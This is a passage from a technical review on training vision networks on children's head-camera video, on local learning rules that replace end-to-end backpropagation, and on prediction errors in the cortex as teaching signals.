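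Over five minutes, the child's view changes constantly as their head turns, but the high chair stays. Frames that look quite different share a target, so the network has to find what they have in common. This favours slow features, the same preference that made LeWorldModel lose the ball in Pong. The preference does less harm here because the tests require naming things like chairs and cats, which also change slowly. The program cropped out the printed timestamps, which the network could have used to identify the episode without recognising the scene.

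The main test was a linear probe on about 58,000 frames, labelled with 26 classes using annotations of what S was looking at. Temporal classification beat two versions of MoCo trained on the same video, and sometimes beat a network trained on ImageNet. The test frames came from recordings that S's network had already trained on, which inflates its score. But networks trained on A's or Y's video also did well on S's frames, so the result doesn't depend on the network having memorised S's house.

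On ImageNet, the networks were much weaker. A linear probe scored 20.9% after training on S's video, about 25% after training on all three children's, and 1.2% with an untrained network. CPC had reached 48.7% in 2018 with a much larger network trained on ImageNet's own photographs. Orhan, Gupta and Lake's best training recipe used recolouring and greyscale, which they call unrealistic.

### How close to an ImageNet model

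Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, repeated the experiment with larger networks and several kinds of training. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learner before it receives any data. Some psychologists think infants are born with such assumptions about objects, people and space. Orhan and Lake used general-purpose vision transformers, which have no such assumptions built in.

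DINO gave the best results. The table shows each network's average score over nine classification and segmentation tests, as a percentage of the same design's score after training without labels on all of ImageNet with DINO.

| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips (Kinetics) | 74.5 |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
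| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| Untrained network | 18.6 |

The standard errors are about 6 to 8 points, so the order of the middle rows means little. An untrained network scores 18.6, and training on the video from S closed about 63% of the gap between that score and the score from training on all of ImageNet.

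A tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. S's recordings contain about 3.5 million frames at the five frames a second that Orhan and Lake used, so by this measure one photograph was worth about 27 frames of the child's video. Adding the recordings of A and Y more than doubled the hours but raised the score by only half a point.

The networks trained on SAYCam also responded more to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, which suggests the cause is too little variety in backgrounds rather than the child's viewpoint itself.

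Augmentations, the hand-chosen changes made to images during training, matter here too. Of the three training methods, the masked autoencoder needs the fewest, and it did worst. Orhan and Lake suggest that human vision, which is sharp only at the centre, may do something similar to random cropping, a common augmentation.

### Equal hours of child video and web video

In the table, training on 200 hours of YouTube clips scored less than five points higher than training on 194 hours of one child's recordings. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, using a method that learns from motion. They hid 90% of the patches in clips of about four seconds and trained a network with 633 million weights to predict the missing pixels. They then trained the whole network further on 10 or 50 labelled clips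 per type of action.

Training on S's video gave similar accuracy on both action benchmarks to training on 200 hours of Kinetics. Training on the full Kinetics collection, which has 1,330 hours, gave higher accuracy than either. Adding video from the other two children did not improve accuracy, perhaps because some of their clips are too dark.

They also trained an otherwise identical network on still frames from S's video. After further training on about 25 labelled photographs per ImageNet category, the network trained on video scored 69% and the one trained on still frames scored 57%. The advantage was large on stylised pictures and sketches, which suggests that the video-trained network relied more on shape than on texture. Video training also hid more of each frame, 90% against 80%, so motion may not explain the whole advantage. Kuhn and colleagues found that training LeVJEPA on clips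 made object recognition slightly worse.

In these two comparisons, a child's recordings are about as useful as the same number of hours of YouTube, or slightly less so. In *BabyVLM*, Wang, Chandra and Liu (2025) rewrote existing image and text datasets in a child-directed form. Models trained on the rewritten data did better than models trained on SAYCam or on the same amount of ordinary data. However, the researchers also designed the tests, with the same aim as the data.

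### Adding the words the child heard

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of S's recordings, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people said at the time. One encoder processed the frames and another the words, and a contrastive loss trained them to match each frame with its transcript.

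The network learned to match many everyday words with the right objects, including examples of those objects that were not in its training data. It learned the names from the speech in the recordings. Temporal classification can't do this, because its representations have no names attached until someone trains a probe with labels.

Those names come from people, who pick out the ball from everything else in the room as a caption writer does, so the experiment is weakly supervised. This is reasonable for a model of word learning, because children do hear speech, but the experiment isn't evidence about what sensory prediction can achieve alone. Mao, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, adds that the model struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes.

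### BabyZWM: moving one patch to find an object

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a predictor on BabyView and used it without a probe trained on labels. Their model, BabyZWM, receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later. It predicts the remaining pixels of the second frame, and backpropagation reduces the squared error. The only augmentation is a random crop, the same for both frames.

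The few visible patches show how things have moved, and the first frame shows what they look like. After training, people can therefore put questions to the model by altering its input. To find the outline of a cup, the program

1. shifts one patch of the cup to a new position in the second frame;
2. has the network predict the rest of that frame;
3. marks every pixel that moved along with the patch.

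When part of a cup is moved, the rest of the cup moves too and the table doesn't. The program follows a point from one frame to the next by making a small mark on the first frame and checking where the prediction changes. The same procedure gives depth when applied to images from two side-by-side cameras, because near things shift more between the views.

BabyZWM judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It was competitive with supervised systems at tracking points in real videos, slightly behind them on synthetic ones, and close to several supervised systems at outlining objects. Training on only 132 hours of recordings from one child gave similar results on most tasks.

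BabyZWM's performance fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames, so the uneven masking matters. When they read its representations by matching similar patches, as they did for the other models, it beat DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 at tracking and depth but did worse than DINOv3 at outlining objects. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the procedures used to extract answers from it, which people wrote separately for each task. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built equivalent procedures into the brain, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

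Switching to child video also hurt BabyZWM less than V-JEPA 2. Training on BabyView made V-JEPA 2's features 10.4% worse at predicting recorded brain responses in higher visual areas, but made the smaller ZWM's only 2.1% worse. On a test in which a hand pushes or lifts objects, the standard V-JEPA 2 and BabyZWM both scored close to 100%, but the V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. That test is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is.

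The visible patches also limit what BabyZWM can learn. Like TDV's difference images, they reveal most of the movement, so the network seldom has to infer what will happen next. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions blur when more than one outcome is possible. The model has no memory beyond two frames and learns no categories.

### Impossible events after infant video

Tests with impossible events are closer to what psychologists do with infants, but child video has helped little on them. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, which is chance. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of YouTube tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. People scored 96%. Because every model scored so close to chance,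 the test can't show whether child video is better or worse than web video. Su and colleagues suspect that what's missing is the infant's own movement, which BabyView's motion sensors might help to supply.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a small V-JEPA on BabyView. It scored near 50% on one set of impossible events and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys, where Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA had reached 98%. But the web-trained V-JEPA in Xu and Cai's comparison had an encoder seven times larger and processed about a hundred times as many clips, so its advantage may be unrelated to the kind of video.

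They also checked where in the picture the prediction error rose. The usual score averages the error over the whole frame, so an unrelated change in the background can produce a correct answer. Partway through training, the BabyView model gave these results on 150 pairs of videos:

| | Error higher at the impossible event | Error not higher there |
|---|---|---|
| Error higher over the whole frame | 47 | 19 |
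| Error not higher over the whole frame | 24 | 60 |

The usual scoring method counts 66 pairs as correct, fewer than the 75 expected from guessing, and in 19 of those 66 the error was no higher at the event. On whether objects move along continuous paths, the V-JEPA trained on SAYCam scored about 80% by the usual method and 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the region of the event. With the same change, the larger web-trained model's score rose from about 68% to 73%. A high score from a network trained on infant video therefore needs this check before anyone compares it with an infant's.

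### The same kitchen again

Infants mostly see the same few people and objects. Smith and Slone (2017) report in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* that three people account for about 80% of the faces in head-camera images from the first year. A few kinds of object are nearly always present, and most kinds are rare.

Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, which is a particular problem for contrastive training. A frame from two minutes earlier that shows the same high chair can be used as a negative example, and the loss then pushes apart the representations of two pictures of the same object. Orhan, Gupta and Lake suspect that such correlations explain why MoCo did worse than temporal classification.

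Most of these experiments shuffle the recordings, so that each batch mixes frames from many months. This avoids part of the difficulty, because a child has to learn from events in the order they happen. *Memory Storyboard* (2025) studies learning from frames in order, using a program that keeps a limited store of past frames to mix with new ones. A store of 50,000 frames holds only 0.27% of SAYCam.

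To test the effect of order directly, Aw and colleagues trained a model on one child's clips in order of age, in a single pass, shuffling only within windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. It performed about as well as the shuffled version. But BabyZWM has no decoys, and its task involves two frames less than half a second apart, so repetition may harm it less than it harms contrastive methods.

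### Who chose the view

The child also selected some of what the camera recorded by turning towards things, picking them up and holding them close. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) compared infants' and parents' video of their play together. Given 200 moments when someone named an object, a model trained on the infants' view scored 16.1% at matching names to objects, and one trained on the parents' view scored 8.3%. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (Tsutsui and Crandall, 2021) found that children's views of the objects they attend to are more varied than adults', and that imitating this variety helps train image classifiers.

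A head camera captures only part of this choice. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, it records what is in view, not what the infant looks at, and infants who hear a name tend to settle on one object. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to crop each frame around the point where a toddler was looking. They trained a network to make its representation change slowly over time, and it learned to recognise objects from different angles better with the toddlers' own pattern of gaze. Keeping the crop small, like the sharp centre of human vision, was crucial.

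The order in which a child sees things may also help learning. Babies first see mostly what others bring to them, then a lot of floor, then more of the room. In *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), a learner improved faster when its examples came in long runs of one object, as they do when a child plays. But Aw and colleagues' model performed about the same with or without the child's order.

A network trained on these recordings benefits from the child's choices of what to look at, although it can't choose its own views. The child had also been learning for at least five or six months before the recordings began. According to studies that Orhan, Gupta and Lake cite, infants can tell some kinds of animal apart by three or four months. So the experiments use views selected by a partly trained visual system and leave out the first months of its development.

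### Counting hours

At 12 waking hours a day, the 194 hours of recordings from S equal about 16 days of waking life. By the age of two and a half, a child has been awake for about 11,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 160 times that many hours of video, or roughly 400 years of waking life.

Children are more efficient than networks in some respects, but these figures measure the gap in hours of video, which is a crude unit. A child also hears, touches and acts, and has sharper vision than a SAYCam camera. The unit also hides repetition, because a network can go over the same footage many times. Xu and Cai's model processed about 1,500 hours' worth of clips from a collection of 868 hours.

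Orhan, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how well a model would do if trained on as much video as a child sees. They trained on 0.2, 2, 19 and 194 hours from S, fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the hours, and extended it. By this estimate, a hundred times more video would add over 30 points on Something-Something with 50 labelled clips per action. The estimate is uncertain because it extends the line far beyond the four amounts of video tested, and accuracy has to level off at some point.

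In the debate about innate knowledge, a network's success at learning from a child's recordings is stronger evidence than its failure. If a general-purpose network learns to group animals or outline objects from a small part of one child's visual input, then those abilities don't require inborn knowledge of animals or objects, though children may not learn them the same way. A network that fails may have needed more hours of video, touch or control of its own gaze, so the low scores on IntPhys 2 are weak evidence that infants need innate knowledge of physics.

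All of these networks learned by backpropagation through many layers. Orhan and Lake warn that a brain without an equivalent method might learn less from the same input and need more built in from the start.

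## Networks trained without an error signal from the top layer

The systems described so far replaced the label but kept the backward pass through the whole network. Local learning drops that pass too. Each layer, or block of layers, trains on its own loss and receives no error signal from the layers above.

Self-supervision makes it easier to try training a network without an error signal from the top layer. A label gives the last layer a target but gives earlier layers no obvious one. The next video frame, or a second view of the same photograph, produces a response in every layer, so each layer can be trained to predict its own response.

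### Training in separate blocks

In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) cut the network from contrastive predictive coding (CPC) into blocks. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, gives each block its own InfoNCE loss. Each block predicts its own future outputs from its current output alone, whereas CPC used a running summary of the past. A stop-gradient between blocks makes each block treat the output of the block below as fixed data. In the two-weight network of the first section, the hidden weight's gradient contained a factor of 2, which the program had to read from the output weight. A block boundary between the two weights would remove that factor, because the hidden weight's gradient would come only from a loss on the hidden value.

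"Putting An End to End-to-End" (2019) cut a ResNet-50 into three blocks and trained each on its own self-supervised loss, with no gradients passing between blocks. It tested this on STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with many more unlabelled images than labelled ones. A linear probe on the last block scored 81.9%, against 80.5% for contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trained end to end. CPC's score varied by about 3 points from run to run, so the two are tied. When the network was trained on labels instead, training the blocks separately lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 65.2%.

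On speech, Greedy InfoMax was 2.4 points behind CPC at identifying speech sounds (62.5% against 64.9%) and level with it at identifying speakers. It still needed backpropagation through time, but only to train the recurrent network on top, which summarised the preceding sound. Without this step, accuracy on speech sounds fell to 55.5%.

Blocks can also train one after another, which cut memory use from 7.0 to 2.5 gigabytes for the first block, with 79.8% accuracy on STL-10.

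Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to ImageNet in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, using a loss from *Barlow Twins* (2021) that needs no decoys. The network processes two altered views of each image in a batch. The program then computes Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across the batch between output i for one view and output j for the other:

loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

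The first sum rewards each output for agreeing across views, and the second penalises different outputs for carrying the same information. Suppose there are two outputs and λ is 0.16. If each output has a correlation of 0.9 with itself across views and 0.2 with the other output, the loss is 0.02 + 0.013 = 0.033. If both outputs encode the same feature, all four correlations are 0.9 and the loss is 0.28. If the outputs are constant, all four correlations are zero and the loss is 2.

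Siddiqui and colleagues trained the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 separately with the Barlow Twins loss. A linear probe reached 70.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.6% when the same network was trained end to end. *Barlow Twins* reports 73.2% for end-to-end training and 76.5% for training on labels.

So a network can do nearly as well without a full backward pass. But backpropagation still runs through all the layers within each block, and the four blocks in a ResNet-50 have between 9 and 18 layers each.

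### A rule for a single connection

In *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2021) shrank the block to one layer. With InfoNCE, a neuron still couldn't follow the learning rule, because the loss compares the true future with all its decoys at once, so something has to store and replay the decoys. Their rule, CLAPP (contrastive, local and predictive plasticity), takes one input at a time.

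The scenario is an animal that watches a moving object and then shifts its gaze to another. While the gaze stays put, a layer's activity a moment ago should predict its activity now. After a shift it shouldn't, so the new object works as a decoy. For each layer, the score is

u = Σⱼ zⱼ pⱼ, with p = W_pred c

where z is the layer's activity now, c its activity a moment earlier and p the prediction, which reaches each neuron through its own set of weights. The loss is

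loss = max(0, 1 − y u)

with y = 1 if the gaze stayed and y = −1 if it moved. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity 0.6 and 0.4 and predictions 0.5 and −0.2. The score is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The loss is 0.78 if the gaze stayed and 1.22 if it moved.

The learning rule follows from asking how the score depends on one weight, the one from input i to neuron j. A small increase in the weight raises the neuron's total input at a rate xᵢ, the activity of that input. The neuron's activity then rises by that amount times the slope of its response curve, ρ′(aⱼ), and the score rises by that times pⱼ. Multiplying these together and moving against the gradient of the loss gives

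ΔWⱼᵢ = γ · pⱼ · ρ′(aⱼ) · xᵢ

- xᵢ is the activity before the synapse, the junction where one neuron's signal reaches the next.
- ρ′(aⱼ) depends only on the neuron after the synapse. For a rectified unit, which outputs 0 when its total input is negative, it is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent.
- pⱼ is the prediction. Illing and colleagues assign it to the neuron's apical dendrites, branches far from the cell body, and assume that it affects learning but not firing.
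- γ is a broadcast factor, the same for the whole layer. It equals the step size if the gaze stayed and the score was below 1, minus the step size if the gaze moved and the score was above −1, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, with a step size of 0.1 and an input of 1, the first neuron's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if the gaze stayed in place and falls by 0.05 if the gaze moved. The calculation uses no weights from higher layers.

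The weights that produce a layer's current activity also produced its earlier activity c, so the full gradient has a second part, in which current activity is used to "retrodict" earlier activity. Calculating this part exactly requires a reversed copy of the prediction weights, the same kind of copying that makes backpropagation implausible in a brain. Illing and colleagues instead give the layer a separate set of retrodiction weights. Both sets change by γ times the product of the two neurons' activities, so they tend to become mirror images of each other. Using separate weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while leaving out the second part lowered it by 2 points.

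A layer can't lower this loss by collapsing to constant activity, because its score u would then be the same whether or not the gaze moved. If the two cases are equally common, its average loss is at least 1, which is also the loss of a layer that never responds.

The table shows how much accuracy a six-layer network loses on STL-10 with each simplification. In most rows, the program still compares each true future with 16 decoys at once.

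| Training | Do gradients cross layers? | One input at a time? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | yes | no | 81.1% |
| CLAPP's loss at the top layer | yes | no | 80.3% |
| CLAPP's loss at the top layer | yes | yes | 79.1% |
| CLAPP's loss in two blocks of three layers | within blocks | no | 77.6% |
| CLAPP's loss in every layer | no | no | 75.0% |
| Full CLAPP rule | no | yes | 73.6% |

Blocking the gradients between layers lowers accuracy by about 5 points, far more than any other simplification. The probe's accuracy still rises with each layer up to the fifth, so depth helps. On short videos of human actions, training each layer separately gave higher accuracy than end-to-end training (41.6% against 36.1%), but a network trained on labels reached 51.5%. That test used many decoys at once because the full rule would have taken too long on video.

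### Avoiding collapse without decoys

CLAPP needs a signal that reverses the direction of learning whenever the gaze moves. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, point out that nobody knows whether the brain can switch the sign of learning that quickly. Their rule, latent predictive learning, has no decoys and no switch. For a weight Wⱼ from input j,

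dWⱼ/dt = η xⱼ f′(a) [ −dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄) ]

Here η is the learning rate, xⱼ is the input's activity, z is the neuron's activity, f′(a) is the slope of its response curve, and z̄ and σ² are the recent mean and variance of z.

The term −dz/dt is the predictive part. The weights from active inputs shrink when the neuron's activity rises and grow when it falls, so the neuron comes to respond steadily to whatever stays the same. Alone, this term leads to collapse, because activity is also constant in a neuron that never responds.

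The other term prevents collapse. It strengthens the weights from active inputs when the neuron responds more than usual and weakens them when it responds less, which pushes its responses apart. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. Dividing by the variance makes the term grow as the neuron nears collapse. A typical response differs from the average by about σ, so the term is about λ/σ. If σ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the term grows from about λ to 10λ. At the same time, the predictive term shrinks because nearly constant activity changes little. The two terms balance before the neuron collapses.

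Halvagal and Zenke used a single neuron with two inputs to show what the predictive and Hebbian terms of their learning rule do. One input indicated which of two clusters the data came from and rarely changed from one moment to the next. The other was random noise. With the full rule, the neuron learned to signal the cluster even when the noise was strong. Without the predictive term, it followed the noise once the noise varied more than the cluster input. Without the Hebbian term, its activity fell to zero.

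All the neurons in a layer could still learn the same feature, so the objective also needs a term that decorrelates them, like the second sum in the Barlow Twins loss. With this term, a linear probe on a network trained layer by layer scored 63.2% on STL-10, about twice the 31.6% of a classifier trained on raw pixels. Without the predictive term, the score was 27.0%. The same network trained end to end on the same objective scored 72.5%, so blocking the gradients between layers lowered accuracy by about 9 points. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 11 points, from 70.4% to 59.4%.

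### What a layer throws away

According to Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, a major weakness of local updates is that they tend to discard information that later layers could use.

Suppose a photograph contains two edges, each running either from dark to light (+1) or from light to dark (−1), and one of the augmentations swaps light and dark at random. The swap flips both signs together, so the direction of a single edge is uncorrelated between two views, and a layer trained on agreement between views gains nothing by passing it on. Whether the two edges run the same way stays the same after the swap, because flipping both signs leaves their product unchanged. A later layer could compute this, but only if it receives both directions. In end-to-end training, the later layer's error would propagate back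 and train the first layer to keep them.

How much information a layer needs from the layers above it depends on the task. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) uses a program to search for rules that train each layer on its own loss. The program builds each loss from products of a few nearby quantities, such as inputs, weights and outputs, and adjusts the mixture until training on these local losses lowers the loss of the whole network. The method can also limit how far up the network each layer's rule draws its quantities from. In three-layer networks that classified fragments of handwritten digits, rules that included the next layer up did clearly better than rules restricted to the layer itself. When the task was to reconstruct the input, the restricted rules did about as well.

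They then tested restricted rules with the Barlow Twins loss on whole digits. The average loss was 17.1, compared with 5.5 when backpropagation trained every layer and 22.5 when it trained only the last layer and the two below stayed random. The local rules closed about a third of the gap between those two baselines. The experiment was tiny, with at most about a hundred training steps, and a longer search might find better rules.

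### Sending the top layer's activity down

Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* that local and end-to-end training can make exactly the same changes to the weights. The proof applies to linear networks in which every layer has the same number of neurons and only rotates or reflects its input. Such layers lose no information, so a lower layer can predict whatever the top layer can, if its prediction weights account for the later rotations and reflections. The theorem doesn't cover real networks, which are nonlinear and whose layers often get narrower. In simulations that removed the theorem's conditions one at a time, the local and end-to-end updates diverged, most of all in the earliest layers.

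CLAPP++ is an improved version of the learning rule CLAPP. The original rule averages a layer's activity over the whole image before making predictions, so every position receives the same teaching signal, whereas the errors in backpropagation differ from place to place. CLAPP++ instead has separate prediction weights for different regions. Another change lets each layer use the top layer's response to a second view of the image as the reference for its prediction. The layer receives the top layer's ordinary activity, not an error signal, and learns its own weights for using it, so it needs no copy of the connections between itself and the top layer.

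The table gives linear-probe accuracy for the same six-layer design.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end, CLAPP++ loss | 80.5% | 80.4% | 37.6% |
| End to end, InfoNCE | 80.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| Local, same prediction weights everywhere | 73.2% | 75.1% | 28.2% |
| Local, separate weights for each region | 80.5% | 78.7% | 36.6% |
| Local, with the top layer's activity as well | 81.2% | 79.6% | 37.8% |

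Most of the improvement comes from the separate weights. Feedback from the top layer adds only about a point on each dataset, which is surprising if the main problem with local training is missing information from higher layers. On STL-10, local training is still about a point behind end-to-end training with the same loss and two points behind InfoNCE.

The comparison is modest. Wu, Delrocq and colleagues acknowledge that a ResNet with a better training head would raise the end-to-end scores. Luthra and colleagues trained a SimCLR-style network that reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10 with a probe that used only 100 labelled images per class. Their probe also reads several layers at once, so it can use information that the last layer has dropped.

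The team tried two older substitutes for the backward pass, with CLAPP's loss at the top layer, and both did much worse. Direct feedback through random weights reached 52.3% on STL-10, and a version of predictive coding reached 36.8%, though the team describe their implementations as naive.

### Wider layers

Mansur and Zylberberg tried wider layers instead. A layer with more units can keep more of its input, so width should help local training more than it helps end-to-end training. They trained convolutional networks of four and eight layers on CIFAR-10 with the Barlow Twins loss. The base four-layer network had 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels, which are sets of units that detect the same pattern at every position. They multiplied the channel counts by factors from 0.25 to 32 in the four-layer network and by up to 16 in the eight-layer network.

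In the local version, the program trains the first layer, freezes it, trains the second layer on the first one's output, and so on. Each of the four layers gets 250 passes through the data, for the same total of 1,000 passes as end-to-end training. Freezing avoids a difficulty with training all the layers at once, which is that each layer's input keeps changing. A nearest-neighbour probe measures accuracy.

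Narrow networks did better with end-to-end training, but the gap closed as the networks widened. The table shows how many points of final accuracy each network gained over its base-width version.

| Network | Widening | Layer by layer | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 32 times | +14.76 | +7.97 |
| Eight layers | 16 times | +12.01 | +0.07 |

The two versions of the four-layer network did nearly equally well at 16 times the base width. At 32 times, the layer-by-layer version did better in all three runs. The eight-layer network trained layer by layer did only slightly worse.

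Part of the advantage of layer-by-layer training comes from end-to-end training getting worse over time. In the example run at 32 times the base width, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and then declined to 75.39%. Layer-by-layer training reached 78.29% after 920 passes and stayed near that level. Comparing peaks reduces its advantage in this run from about 3 points to 0.86, and in the widest eight-layer networks the end-to-end peak was higher. But stopping end-to-end training at its peak would require labels, because the training loss does not show when accuracy starts to fall.

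End-to-end backpropagation reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than layer-by-layer training. Beyond a certain point, though, a lower loss no longer meant better object recognition, and in the widest networks the higher loss of layer-by-layer training was an advantage.

Mansur and Zylberberg looked for the cause in how the representations arrange the ten classes. They measured how evenly the differences between class averages spread over independent directions, and how large these differences are relative to the scatter within classes along the same directions. Higher values of both help a classifier. In the widest end-to-end network, the first measure peaked after 160 passes and the second after 220, and both then fell. In the layer-by-layer network, both rose with each added layer and ended higher than the end-to-end peaks. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest, but haven't tested, that freezing may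 protect class structure that long training on a label-free loss would otherwise erode.

The comparison was otherwise fair to end-to-end training, since the researchers chose the training settings to suit it. They did this at the base width and at 8 times that width, but not at 32 times. A schedule with a shrinking step size later improved the wide end-to-end networks, but they remained behind.

Widening the layers can close the gap with end-to-end training, but it requires far more weights. Making every layer 32 times as wide takes the four-layer encoder from roughly 0.4 million to 400 million weights, for a dataset of 60,000 images, each 32 pixels across. The networks are also shallow and lack the shortcut connections that most deep networks have. With SimCLR's loss, the gap also shrank as the networks widened, but end-to-end training kept a small lead even at the largest width. On CIFAR-100,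 the widest layer-by-layer networks again outperformed end-to-end training. Each of these two checks was a single run.

The training isn't fully local either. Each layer trains through a head, a small two-layer network, and backpropagation carries the error through that head into the layer. Because the head has a hidden layer, it can itself compare the two edges from the example above, and its error then trains the layer to supply what the comparison needs. A rule like CLAPP's uses only quantities available at the synapse, so it can't rely on such a head to make the comparison.

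### Larger networks and harder data

None of the single-layer results above involves photographs more than 96 pixels across. Much of the recent evidence on larger problems concerns Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. This method trains each layer to respond strongly to genuine examples and weakly to altered ones. The genuine examples are usually images with the correct label and the altered ones are images with a wrong label, so the method still needs human labels even though it has no backward pass.

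Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, split a twelve-layer network into blocks of different sizes and trained it this way on CIFAR-10, with gradients flowing only within each block.

| Blocks | Layers per block | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 12 | 85.7% |

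The networks in the last two rows both let gradients reach every layer, so the 7 points between them come from the Forward-Forward loss. The other 26 points of the gap come from blocking the gradients. The steady rise with block size also helps explain why Greedy InfoMax and the ImageNet experiment, which used large blocks, lost so little.

There are two proposed explanations for why these networks do worse than networks trained with backpropagation. The first is that when all the layers train at once, each update to a layer changes the input of the next, which has to keep adapting. This can't fully explain the gap for predictive losses, because Greedy InfoMax did slightly worse when its blocks trained one after another on fixed inputs. The second is that the representations of different images become more alike with depth, so the errors within a layer all point in nearly the same direction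 and the layer learns little from having many examples. By one measure, the error signals covered about 2 independent directions in the strictly local network and 32 with backpropagation. Artificially spreading the updates over more directions raised a small Forward-Forward network's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points behind backpropagation. The proof that representations converge assumes random weights, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

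In the same study, Wu, Liu and Chen trained language models to predict the next token, a target that comes from the data, using either backpropagation or a separate prediction loss in each layer. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 7 million weights, backpropagation reached 138 and the local loss 166. With 124 million weights and twelve layers, they reached 28 and 42. Both improved with size, but the ratio between them grew from 1.20 to 1.51. With Forward-Forward's own loss, perplexity went from 3.7 to 9.2 times that of backpropagation.

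Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, found a similar trend with a much stronger Forward-Forward system, which trailed a backpropagation network of the same design by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100. Chen also tested the claim that local learning saves memory. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, the local system needed 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second, while backpropagation with each batch split into small portions needed 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second.

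On 100 ImageNet categories at full resolution, the local system scored 49.4%, even though it trained on labels. A ResNet-50 trained without labels but with end-to-end backpropagation scored 75.6% with a linear probe. The networks differ in design, so the 26-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the backward pass, but its size suggests that the backward pass is harder to replace than the labels on realistic photographs.

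## Evidence from the brain: prediction errors as teaching signals

Animals learn to see with almost no labels and, as far as anyone knows, without a full backward pass. Researchers therefore often cite the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that predicting sensory data can be enough for learning.

The argument from the brain conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the cortex carries prediction errors, which recordings of neurons can establish. The second is that the cortex learns from these errors. Showing this requires tracking how responses change with experience and, ideally, blocking the errors to see whether the change stops. The third and strongest claim is that prediction errors are sufficient for learning, which requires ruling out contributions from reward, the animal's own movements and innate structure.

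### A mismatch between two layers

In an experiment by Jordan and Keller (2020), mice learned that a pattern of stripes slid past them at the speed they ran. When the experimenters froze the stripes while a mouse was still running, most of the neurons they recorded in layer 2/3 of the visual cortex, near the surface, moved closer to firing, while almost all the excitatory neurons in the deeper layer 5 moved further from firing.

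Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, proposed that the mismatch between predicted and actual input drives learning in the upper layers of the cortex. In the textbook account, a visual signal goes from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to layer 4 of the cortex, then to layer 2/3 and then to layer 5. The thalamus also drives layer 5 directly, as early as it drives layer 4, so layer 5 receives the current input while layer 2/3 is still processing the previous one.

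In the model, layer 2/3 combines the older input with context from other brain areas, such as the animal's running speed, and its output predicts layer 5's activity:

z₂₃ = σ(A z₄ + B c)

z₅ = σ(0.3 W z₂₃ + V x)

Here z₄ is layer 4's response to the previous input, c is the context, x is the current input from the thalamus, σ is an S-shaped curve, and A, B, W and V are connection weights. The loss has two parts:

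loss = λₚ × ½ ‖W z₂₃ − z₅‖² + λᵣ × ½ ‖x − D z₅‖²

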